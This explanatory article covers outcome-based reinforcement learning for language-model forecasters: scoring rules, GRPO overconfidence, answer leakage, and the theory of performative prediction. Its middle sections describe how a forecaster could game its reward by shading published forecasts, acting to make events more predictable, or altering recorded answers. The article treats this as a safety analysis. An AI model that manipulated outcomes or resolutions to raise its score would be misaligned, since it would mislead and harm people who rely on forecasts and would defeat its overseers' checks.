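# Training Language Models to Forecast Real-World Events, and Whether It Rewards Influencing Them

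## How language models are trained and scored on real-world questions

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events through research and judgment, usually because there is too little data for a statistical model. Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan for elections, wars or epidemics. Sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open combine volunteers' forecasts into a crowd forecast, while prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. Since 2024, researchers and companies have also built forecasters from large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these developers train the model on forecasting questions. The model outputs a probability, and once the outcome is known, the training program computes a reward from the two.

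A model rewarded for accurate forecasts could in principle increase its reward either by predicting events better or by influencing them to match its forecasts. How much opportunity for influence exists in real training setups depends on how people write the questions, score the answers and update the model.

### One question, from wording to score

In the last months of 2025, while US forces gathered in the Caribbean, 357 people put probabilities on Metaculus' *Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?* The forecasting company Mantic later used the same question as an illustration in a March 2026 guest post, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. (Thinking Machines is an AI company that rents out tools for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model.)

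*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard parts of such a question: a background description, resolution criteria and three dates. The platform publishes the question on the begin date, accepts no forecasts after the close date, and officially settles the answer, a step called resolution, on the resolve date. A smaller question from the same crisis, Metaculus' *Will there be a fatal clash …* (2025), opened on 7 September 2025, closed on 1 November and resolved No a day later, with the crowd's forecast at 1%. Metaculus had also set a "spot scoring time" of 11 September, when it takes a snapshot of the forecasts for scoring.

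A question's resolution criteria often matter more than its headline wording. From 13 October, Good Judgment Open ran a related question, *Before 1 December 2025, will the US publicly acknowledge that it executed a military strike …* (2025). It counted only strikes by the US military on ground targets inside Venezuela that the US government acknowledged, and it excluded accidents, targets in territorial waters and CIA operations. The question closed No, with the crowd at 8%. On 24 December, the CIA hit a Venezuelan port facility with a drone. The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025) describes this as the first known US attack on Venezuelan territory. The Metaculus question resolved Yes, probably because of that strike. Good Judgment Open's criteria would have excluded it as a CIA operation, even with a later deadline.

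A similar dispute arose the following month, after US forces seized President Maduro in a raid. Quartz reported that traders on Polymarket had wagered more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela in 2026. Polymarket announced that the raid did not count because the contract required an offensive meant to establish control over territory, and the price fell below 5%. Strictly speaking, then, a forecaster predicts a ruling under written criteria, and the event matters only because it affects that ruling.

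Forecasters do their research between a question's opening and its close. Human forecasters on the Metaculus question cited the arrival of an aircraft carrier group and the authorization of CIA operations as reasons to raise the probability, and the focus on stopping boats in international waters as a reason to lower it. Mantic splits the same work into two phases. First, search agents, which are language models that issue web searches and read the results, collect material on the military buildup, President Trump's statements and the Venezuelan economy. A summary then goes into the prompt of a second model, which reasons in writing and produces the forecast. The second model describes several scenarios, giving each a weight and a distribution of possible attack dates, and the software calculates the total probability of an attack before the deadline.

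In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer Scott Alexander describes asking a commercial system from FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

Other setups are much simpler. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, the model does no searching. The prompt contains the event, reference material from a given date, the resolution criteria, the closing time, and an instruction to output only a number between 0 and 1.

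### The Brier score, the log score and calibration

At one point, with 302 forecasters taking part, the Metaculus crowd gave the Venezuela question 48%. The most common way to grade such a number is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. The question resolved Yes, so the 48% forecast scored (0.48 − 1)² = 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher log scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

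| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 48% | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus rescales the log score into a "baseline score", on which a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast made with complete certainty scores 100. A forecast of 80% on the Venezuela question would have scored about 68, and a forecast of 5% about −332.

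Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the event has true probability p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when f equals p. If the true probability is 70%, a report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and an exaggerated report of 90% has 0.25. Some other plausible scores reward exaggeration. If a tournament graded people on the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the best report for a 70% event would be 100%. The proof assumes that p does not change with what the forecaster reports.

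A score on one question mixes skill with luck, so evaluators also assess forecasts across many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, divide them into ten bins with the same number of forecasts in each, and compare each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. A bin with an average forecast of 80% in which 70% of the events happened has a gap of 0.10, and the error is the average gap over the ten bins. On their 1,265 test questions, Polymarket's prices had an error of 0.043, compared with 0.093 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

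A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of a site's questions resolve Yes, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. The Brier score accounts for this because it also improves when forecasts move away from the base rate in the right direction. The Thinking Machines recipe uses one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0.750, always answering the base rate scores 0.771, and the trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 0.829.

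### Turning resolutions into training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training is outcome-based when the score depends on how the question resolved. Turtel and colleagues use the negative of the Brier score as the reward. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search while it forecasts, uses one minus the Brier score. The added constant does not change how forecasts rank.

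A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including any searches, the written reasoning and the final probability. Most of these projects build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts on the same question. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Venezuela question and gives probabilities of 30%, 48%, 60% and 80%, and the question resolves Yes.

1. The program computes a reward for each attempt: −0.49, −0.27, −0.16 and −0.04.
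2. It subtracts the group's average, −0.24. The attempts now stand at −0.25, −0.03, +0.08 and +0.20. These differences are the "advantages".
3. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.17. (Turtel and colleagues' better variants and Mantic's version skip this step, which can encourage overconfidence.)
4. The update makes the text of the 60% and 80% attempts more likely and the text of the other two less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable.

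Turtel and colleagues ran GRPO with four rollouts per question, Mantic and *Do Your Own Research* used eight, and the Thinking Machines recipe uses 32. Mantic chose the Brier score over the log score as its reward because training was more stable. This may be because the Brier score, unlike the log score, has a worst possible value.

The 80% attempt gets the most credit here whether its reasoning was sound or it was a lucky guess. On any question that resolves Yes, the highest probability scores best, so a model trained on one such question alone would drift towards 100%. The model can only become calibrated by training on many questions. Among thousands with similar-looking evidence, some resolve No, and confident Yes forecasts on those receive large penalties. These penalties balance the push towards 100% when the stated probability matches how often such questions resolve Yes.

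Training can also reinforce the steps a model takes before it gives its final number. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system that trains forecasting agents on live events, treats the model's search queries as actions that the update can reinforce, but excludes the text that the search tool returns. Whatever the model does during a successful rollout becomes somewhat more likely next time.

### Why past events can stand in for the future

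Training takes thousands of resolved questions, and the average question in Halawi and colleagues' collection took 42 days to resolve. Most developers avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved, but only after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The company already had the answers, but they were too recent to appear in the model's original training text. If developers also supply only news from before a chosen date, the model is in much the same position as a person forecasting on that day.

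The knowledge cutoff has to be real, because telling a model to disregard what it knows does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend ignorance. Developers also cannot always determine the cutoff date. Thinking Machines notes that Qwen3.8 reportedly gives its own cutoff as early 2025, and that the publisher has not confirmed it.

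Answers can also leak to the model in other ways. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish parametric leakage, in which the model learned the outcome during its original training, from feature leakage, in which the prompt contains information from after the forecast date. A single misdated news article can cause feature leakage, so Turtel and colleagues had o3, another OpenAI model, flag test questions with suspicious headlines, and then dropped those questions.

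The choice of simulated forecast dates can leak the answer in a less obvious way. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if it happens. Halawi and colleagues therefore spaced their forecast dates between the question's opening and its scheduled close date. If they had used the actual resolution date instead, the spacing would have hinted at the answer.

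### From 2024 to 2026, and three routes to influence

In 2022 no machine-learning system came close to human forecasters in a prize competition built on Autocast, a set of past tournament questions. Halawi and colleagues narrowed the gap in 2024. Without access to news, the best of the 14 models they tested had a Brier score of 0.208 on questions from after its training cutoff, while the human crowd had 0.149. They added a system to find, filter and summarize news articles, and they fine-tuned a model on its own written forecasts that had beaten the crowd's. The full system, which averaged several forecasts per question, reached 0.179. Combining its forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, better than either alone. Alexander judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best systems had drawn level with top human forecasters by late 2026, and the statistical tie in Wilson's *FutureEval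 Summer 2026 Results* (2026) suggests the same.

Halawi and colleagues' system answered questions that had already resolved. Developers now also forecast open questions, and Xu and colleagues list the feedback from deployed forecasts to outcomes among the field's unsolved problems. Outcome influence is a change in the event caused by the forecaster's published forecast or by its actions, and it could happen in three ways. First, people who can affect the event could see the forecast and act differently because of it. Second, the developer could retrain the model on events that came after its forecasts went out, so that any effect of those forecasts on the events feeds into the reward. Third, a model that can send messages, place trades or run code while it works on a question could act on the event directly.

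## Theory: what a score rewards when the forecaster can change the event

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can estimate the event's probability but not change it. Most work on scoring makes this assumption without stating it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy made it explicit in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast can influence the event. The assumption is safe for tomorrow's rain but fails for traffic, where a forecast of jams sends drivers onto other roads. Researchers call forecasts performative when they change the events they predict. For these forecasts, a proper score does not guarantee honest reports, and how badly it fails depends on how strongly the event responds.

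### A forecast that moves its own event

Suppose a website publishes the probability that a struggling retailer will go bankrupt this year. The retailer's suppliers read the forecast. The higher it is, the more of them demand payment in advance, which makes bankruptcy more likely. Let p be the published forecast and q the probability of bankruptcy once the suppliers have seen it. The simplest possible relationship is a straight line:

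q = a + bp

Here a is the probability of bankruptcy after a forecast of 0%, and b is the strength of the influence. If b is 0.4, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the probability by four. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= q − 2pq + p²
= a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p²

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, only one forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it equals the event's probability once the forecast is out. That forecast is a/(1 − b), or 33%, and its expected score is 0.222. A forecast of 0% has the lowest, and so best, expected score of 0.2, because with these numbers the formula reduces to 0.2 + 0.2p².

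| Published forecast p | Resulting probability q | Squared error (p − q)² | Remaining uncertainty q(1 − q) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 24% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.000 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore publish 0%, knowing that the retailer will still fail one time in five.

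Most published forecasts probably have much less influence than this. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.02, the self-fulfilling forecast is 30.6% and the best-scoring one is 30.2%. Choosing the second over the first improves the expected score by about 0.000016. Chance affects the score on a single question far more. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, a standard deviation of about 0.18. A developer would have to average more than 100 million questions before the standard error was as small as the improvement.

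The same algebra gives a general rule for the linear case. Call the self-fulfilling forecast p\*. When b is below one half, the best-scoring forecast lies below p\* by

b(½ − p\*)/(1 − 2b)

or at 0% or 100% if the formula overshoots. For p\* above 50% the expression is negative, so the best-scoring forecast lies above p\*. Either way the forecaster gains by exaggerating towards the nearer extreme, and the gain disappears only when p\* is exactly 50%. Once b exceeds one half, the curve of expected scores bends the other way and the best forecast is always 0% or 100%.

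Influence can also push the outcome away from the forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylized epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. The wave therefore occurs exactly when the forecast is 50% or lower, so no forecast can be correct. A forecast of 50% gets the best Brier score, but the policymakers then do nothing and the wave occurs.

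### Why predictability pays

The last three columns of the table show where the incentive comes from. As in the proof of properness, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The remaining uncertainty is the expected penalty for even a perfectly informed forecaster. It is largest when the event's probability, q, is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%. It was a constant in that proof, but once the forecast can change q, the forecaster can also improve its expected score by making the event more predictable.

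Near the self-fulfilling forecast, the gain from predictability outweighs the loss of accuracy, unless that forecast is 50%. Lowering the retailer forecast from 33% to 30% moves the probability to 32%. The two-point error adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty because the error is squared, while the remaining uncertainty falls by 0.0046. The forecaster keeps lowering the forecast until a further cut would increase the penalty for error as much as it reduces the uncertainty, or until the forecast reaches 0%.

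Changing to another proper score does not remove this incentive. Under any strictly proper score (taking higher scores as better), an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability, so it is higher towards 0, 1 or both than in the middle. The Brier and log scores are symmetric between Yes and No. Some others reward Yes more than No, which gives the forecaster a stake in a particular outcome.

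So far the forecaster has influenced the event only through the number it publishes. A forecaster that can also act has a much simpler way to improve its score. If an event has a probability of 50%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25. If the forecaster first raises the probability to 90% and then honestly reports 90%, the expected score is 0.09. This improvement of 0.16 is about seven times what the retailer's forecaster gained by publishing 0% instead of 33%, and about 10,000 times the gain in the case with weak influence. Lowering the probability to 10% and reporting that would improve the score by the same amount.

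Forecasts also stay accurate when the forecaster influences the events. A calibration check will expose a forecaster that publishes 0% for events that happen 20% of the time. But a forecaster that moves the probability of events to 90% and reports 90% is perfectly calibrated, and it looks skilled to anyone who sees only the forecasts and resolutions.

The size of the reward depends on the event's initial probability. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% improves the expected score by 0.01, while raising it from 80% to 90% improves it by 0.07. Per percentage point of influence, the Brier score therefore most rewards making likely events nearly certain and unlikely ones nearly impossible. A forecaster following this incentive would usually reinforce the outcome that was already likely, which would make its influence harder to notice.

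Writers on AI safety raised the concern about predictability well before companies trained language models this way. They call a system that only answers questions an "oracle". *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market, and argues that attempts to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even without a self-fulfilling forecast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that people would refuse to carry out plans that the forecast made look catastrophic. Their refusal would rule out some bad outcomes, but it would also reward the oracle for finding predictable futures that merely look good to whoever reads the forecast.

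### How far the best forecast can lie from an honest one

Chan (2022) showed, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that strictly proper scores can fail to deter manipulation in one model of yes-or-no forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), gives the most general treatment. It considers an expert, human or AI, who knows how every possible forecast would change the probabilities of the outcomes, while the person asking for the forecast does not. A forecast is "performatively optimal" if it has the best expected score after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. It is a "fixed point", or self-fulfilling, if it equals what the expert believes after making it. The paper uses fixed points as its standard of honesty because readers can rely on them when making decisions.

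Their first results show that the retailer example is typical. For every strictly proper score and every fixed point other than complete certainty, they construct a response that has only that fixed point but under which some other forecast scores better. They can do this even when moving the forecast by one point changes the event's probability by less than one point. When the response is instead drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is, with probability one, not a fixed point, again setting aside forecasts of complete certainty.

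They also prove limits on the dishonesty. Let L be the steepest slope of the response, which in the linear example is just b. Under the Brier score, for a yes-or-no question:

- the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most L/2
- if L is below 1, it differs from the fixed point by at most L/(2(1 − L))

(The published versions are √2 times larger because they measure distance over both outcomes.) For the retailer with b = 0.4, the limits are 20 and 33 percentage points, and publishing 0% reaches both. With b = 0.02, they are about one point each. The log score has a tighter limit on inaccuracy, about 0.22L. Mantic chose the Brier score for stable training, so its choice has a small theoretical disadvantage if the forecasts influence events.

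To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses for questions with five possible answers. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These random responses were strong, closer to the retailer with b = 0.4 than to the one with b = 0.02, so the averages describe a forecaster whose readers react a great deal and are poor estimates for an ordinary tournament question.

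Designing a better score is only a limited remedy. For yes-or-no questions, some proper scores bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. But under these scores, the penalty for the same mistake varies exponentially from one probability to another, so a model trained on one might learn to be much more careful near 67% than near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. Other remedies, such as asking for forecasts conditional on how readers respond or scoring forecasters against each other, change more than the scoring formula.

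An operator cannot ensure safety by asking only questions that have a single, harmless fixed point. The appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* contains a counterexample. Suppose the event is that a ceasefire holds, and the parties' behavior depends heavily on what the forecast leads them to expect. The only fixed point is 80%, and below it, each one-point drop in the forecast lowers the probability that the ceasefire holds by 0.97 points. An honest forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A forecast of 0% has the best expected score, 0.024, because it reduces that probability to 2.4%. A calibration check would hardly detect this, since the forecast is within 2.4 points of the resulting probability.

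With several fixed points, the forecaster has even more room to influence the event. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, where depositors' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-fulfilling. Applying the Brier score to their response curve gives an expected score of 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. But a forecast of 100% has the best expected score, 0.054, even though depositors who read it start a run with a probability of only about 95%. This can happen even if no depositor wants a run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people may bring about a bad forecast if it is rational for each of them individually, as withdrawing money is here.

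All these results describe an expert who knows how readers will react to its forecast and maximizes its expected score. Real forecasters can only guess at that reaction, and they may not be maximizing anything.

### What training can and cannot reinforce

Training moves a model towards the best-scoring forecast only if rollouts closer to that forecast get higher rewards. Whether they do depends on when the outcome became fixed.

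In archived training, the event is over before the rollout starts. Suppose a model, while forecasting whether the United States would attack Venezuela, happens to write a message urging a journalist to report on the military buildup. The answer was already Yes. All the rollouts that GRPO compares are scored against that answer, so their rewards can differ only if their probabilities differ. If the message appears in a rollout with a good forecast, it may receive some credit by accident. Over thousands of questions these accidents cancel out, because nothing the model does in a rollout can change a past event. In the linear example, using past events sets b to zero, which makes the Brier score proper again.

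This argument covers only changes to the event itself. A model that could alter the file of recorded answers or look up the resolution could still raise its reward without forecasting better.

If the outcome comes after the forecast and responds to it, the training method can affect which forecasts the model learns to make. Oesterheld and colleagues compare two kinds of update. The first treats the outcome that occurred as given and adjusts the forecast based on how a slightly different one would have scored. Under suitable conditions, this leads to fixed points. The second, the policy gradient, samples different forecasts and reinforces those that score better. If each forecast affected its own outcome, the scores include that effect, so this method leads to performatively optimal forecasts.

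For the retailer with b = 0.4, the two methods can move the forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the model forecasts 30%, and the probability of bankruptcy is then 32%. An update that takes outcomes as given raises the forecast towards 33%, because bankruptcies are slightly more frequent than forecast. A policy gradient lowers it towards 0%, because lower forecasts have been receiving better scores.

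GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which makes no difference on archived questions but could in a live loop. However, several rollouts in a live loop usually share one outcome, and how much of a forecast's effect on the event reaches the update depends on how the loop assigns credit.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes fixed outcomes a design principle. It proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which the objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep may depend only on a fixed dataset, never on what happens after the developer deploys a prediction. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Developers who later observe those effects may add them to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary facts about the world.

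Bengio and colleagues support this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training increases that share. The theorem does not show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because sustained harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training should not favor them because no part of the reward depends on consequences. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has yet built the system to its full specification, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify consequence-invariance from a model's behavior alone.

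### How influence could arise anyway

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, asks how a model could come to exploit its influence if nobody deliberately trains it on the consequences of its forecasts. Three of the answers apply to today's forecasters: the model might learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, developers or markets might select models that have influence, or a model trained on past events might behave differently once it can affect new ones. (Hudson's fourth covers powerful models that developers build without gradient-based training.)

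A model that had learned to search would consider several possible forecasts and report the one it expects to score best, instead of estimating the probability directly. On past events, both methods give the same answer. On the retailer question, if the model knows how suppliers will react, direct estimation gives 33% and search gives 0%. Even a model whose only objective is to match its forecast to the resulting probability would have to look for a fixed point, and *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, another Alignment Forum post, warns that such a model may optimize outcomes to find one.

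The objection to this route is that ordinary training gives a model little reason to take it. On archived questions, working out the effect of its own forecast does not improve the model's score. It also uses up reasoning that could have gone into the question and risks mistakes, so simply reporting an estimate scores at least as well. This is a good reason to expect that forecasting practice alone will rarely produce this behavior, but not a strong guarantee, because training does little to discourage a procedure that barely lowers scores on past events.

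Selecting models by their scores on live questions can reward influence even if each model was trained only on fixed data. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model on archived questions, publishes each version's forecasts on a different set of live questions, and keeps the version with the best scores. This selection favors versions whose forecasts influenced events in ways that improved their scores, even though no training update rewarded influence. Bengio and colleagues rule out this practice. The appendix by Oesterheld and colleagues makes a similar point about automated searches over training settings. If the search ranks settings by accumulated live score, it will favor those that produce models that exploit their influence. Customers apply the same pressure more slowly when they switch to the forecaster with the best record.

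The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of influence. No realistic selection process could detect slightly shaded forecasts with b = 0.02, because that would take 100 million questions. Actions are easier to select for. If one version raised the probability of the event from 50% to 90% on one question in every hundred, its average Brier score would improve by 0.0016. That is 100 times the gain from shading every forecast, but still small next to differences in skill. The trained Qwen model in the Thinking Machines recipe, for example, beat a constant base-rate forecast by 0.058. With noise of 0.18 per question, a company would need roughly 13,000 resolved questions before the noise in the average fell to the size of the advantage. Selection on live scores will mostly pick better forecasters unless some version influences a substantial share of its questions.

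Generalization is the hardest of the three to assess from theory. Rewards from past events cannot distinguish a model that has learned to report what it believes from one that has learned to get a low Brier score, because the two behave identically as long as outcomes are fixed. Their behavior diverges when an operator publishes the forecasts or gives the model tools, and the model recognizes that its output can affect the outcome. The model that learned to get a low score could then start using its influence without any new training.

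The lack of direct training pressure is again some reassurance, because a model has to represent its own score as a goal before it can pursue that goal in new circumstances, and forecasting practice alone gives it no special reason to do so. But developers do not start from a blank model. Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor should not begin as a pretrained language model, but the forecasters that companies train today do. Many of the underlying models have also already gone through reinforcement learning on other tasks, in which their actions did change the result and the reward. Fixed outcomes keep the forecasting stage from rewarding influence, but they do not remove any tendency to pursue reward that the model acquired earlier.

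## Training experiments on questions that have already resolved

Training cannot reward a model for influencing an event that was over before the model made its forecast. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether a model can still learn to forecast well when trained only on such events, and most used a similar design. They gathered the research on each question in advance and put it in the prompt. The model reasoned in writing and stated a probability, and training changed only how it got from the research to that probability.

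*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from failing to find evidence that was available on the forecast date, and a reporting gap, which comes from turning the evidence it did find into the wrong probability. Training on prepared research can narrow only the reporting gap.

### A small model trained on Polymarket questions

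Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random forecast date for each, and added news headlines from before that date to the prompt. Many Polymarket questions are about minor events in the near future. Two questions in the test set are whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on 19 February and whether Southampton would win a particular football match.

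The model saw each question once, in chronological order. Turtel and colleagues call this online training, although all the events had already happened. They avoided a second pass because a model that sees the same questions again starts to memorize the answers. The Thinking Machines recipe makes two passes over 1,024 questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found no notable difference between chronological and shuffled order.

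Turtel and colleagues tested on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. They kept only questions whose scheduled close had already passed, because including others that had resolved early would have overrepresented Yes outcomes.

A second round of experiments added 100,000 questions written by a language model to the training set. It also compared several training algorithms, including a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation and ReMax, which measures each reward against a learned baseline. The results below are for models trained on the larger set. A response without a readable probability counts as a forecast of 50%.

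| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a trading simulation, the ReMax forecasts earned a return of about 10%. The lead over o1, a far larger model, is less certain. The ReMax ensemble's advantage of 0.011 was statistically significant, but the modified GRPO model's advantage of 0.010 was not. Combining several forecasts usually improves accuracy, so some of the ensemble's lead may not come from training. A single ReMax model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

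Fine-tuning might also help for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, such as giving the model practice with the format. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, included a control for this. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the correct outcomes and another with randomized ones. The first reached a Brier score of 0.197. The control scored 0.212, almost the same as the original model's 0.211, so the improvement came from the correct outcomes.

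### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO produced too many extreme forecasts. Without extra safeguards, the model that Turtel and colleagues trained with it put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with President Macron, the model reasoned that this was extremely unlikely and answered 0.000. When Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

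A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose one kind of question resolves Yes 80% of the time, and the model makes two attempts at each question, forecasting 70% in one and 90% in the other. Both forecasts are ten points from the true rate, so training should favor neither.

1. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.09 for the 70% attempt and −0.01 for the 90% attempt. Subtracting the average gives the 90% attempt an advantage of +0.04.
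2. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the 90% attempt has an advantage of −0.16.
3. The event happens four times as often as not, but the penalty when it doesn't is four times as large. The average advantage is 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0, so the model has no reason to move in either direction.
4. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the two rewards, which is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The advantage becomes +1 or −1.
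5. The average advantage of the 90% attempt is now 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training pushes the model towards 90%.

After the division, the advantages reflect only which attempt came closer, not how heavily each mistake was penalized. When most questions resolve Yes, the higher forecast is usually the closer one. Attempts at 90% and 99% would again give the higher forecast an average advantage of +0.6, so the forecasts keep drifting towards 100%.

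Larger groups of attempts show the same tendency. Ye and colleagues prove that in a very large group, standard GRPO trains the model towards a distorted target. To get this target, divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to one. If the attempts cluster closely around a forecast f and the event has true probability p, the target under the Brier score is approximately

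pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If an event's true probability is 80% and the model answers 80%, training therefore pushes it towards 94%, and once it reaches 94%, towards 98%. For an event with a true probability of 60%, the first target is 69%. The log score gives the same formula, so switching to it would not help.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same effect in a simulation with no news or written reasoning. Their toy model chose one of 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of Yes answers. Standard GRPO trained it to choose the lowest available probability when the true rate was below 50% and the highest when it was above. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When they trained a real language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments,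 the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the forecasts were on the correct side of 50% about equally often with and without the division, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues show that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another. Chandak and colleagues, like Mantic, left the division out.

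In theory, a forecaster whose published forecasts affect events usually gains by exaggerating towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The GRPO model exaggerated in the same direction even though it could not affect the outcomes. An operator who finds exaggerated forecasts would therefore have to rule out an ordinary training fault before suspecting influence.

### Gibberish and damaged reasoning

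Removing the division made the model less overconfident, but its writing got worse. Some responses switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others broke off mid-word. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so the update also reinforces a garbled argument that ends in a good forecast.

Turtel and colleagues added guardrails to prevent this. An automatic scorer lowered a response's reward if it contained passages in other languages or nonsense text, or if it lacked an explanation, and could add a bonus for a good explanation. With the guardrails and the larger training set, gibberish became less common, though some ungrammatical fragments remained, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Because they changed the data and the guardrails together, the comparison does not show how much the guardrails contributed. The share of extreme forecasts is also only a rough indicator.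 One test question asked whether London's highest temperature on a given day would fall between 37 and 38°F, and a forecast close to zero may be reasonable for such a narrow range.

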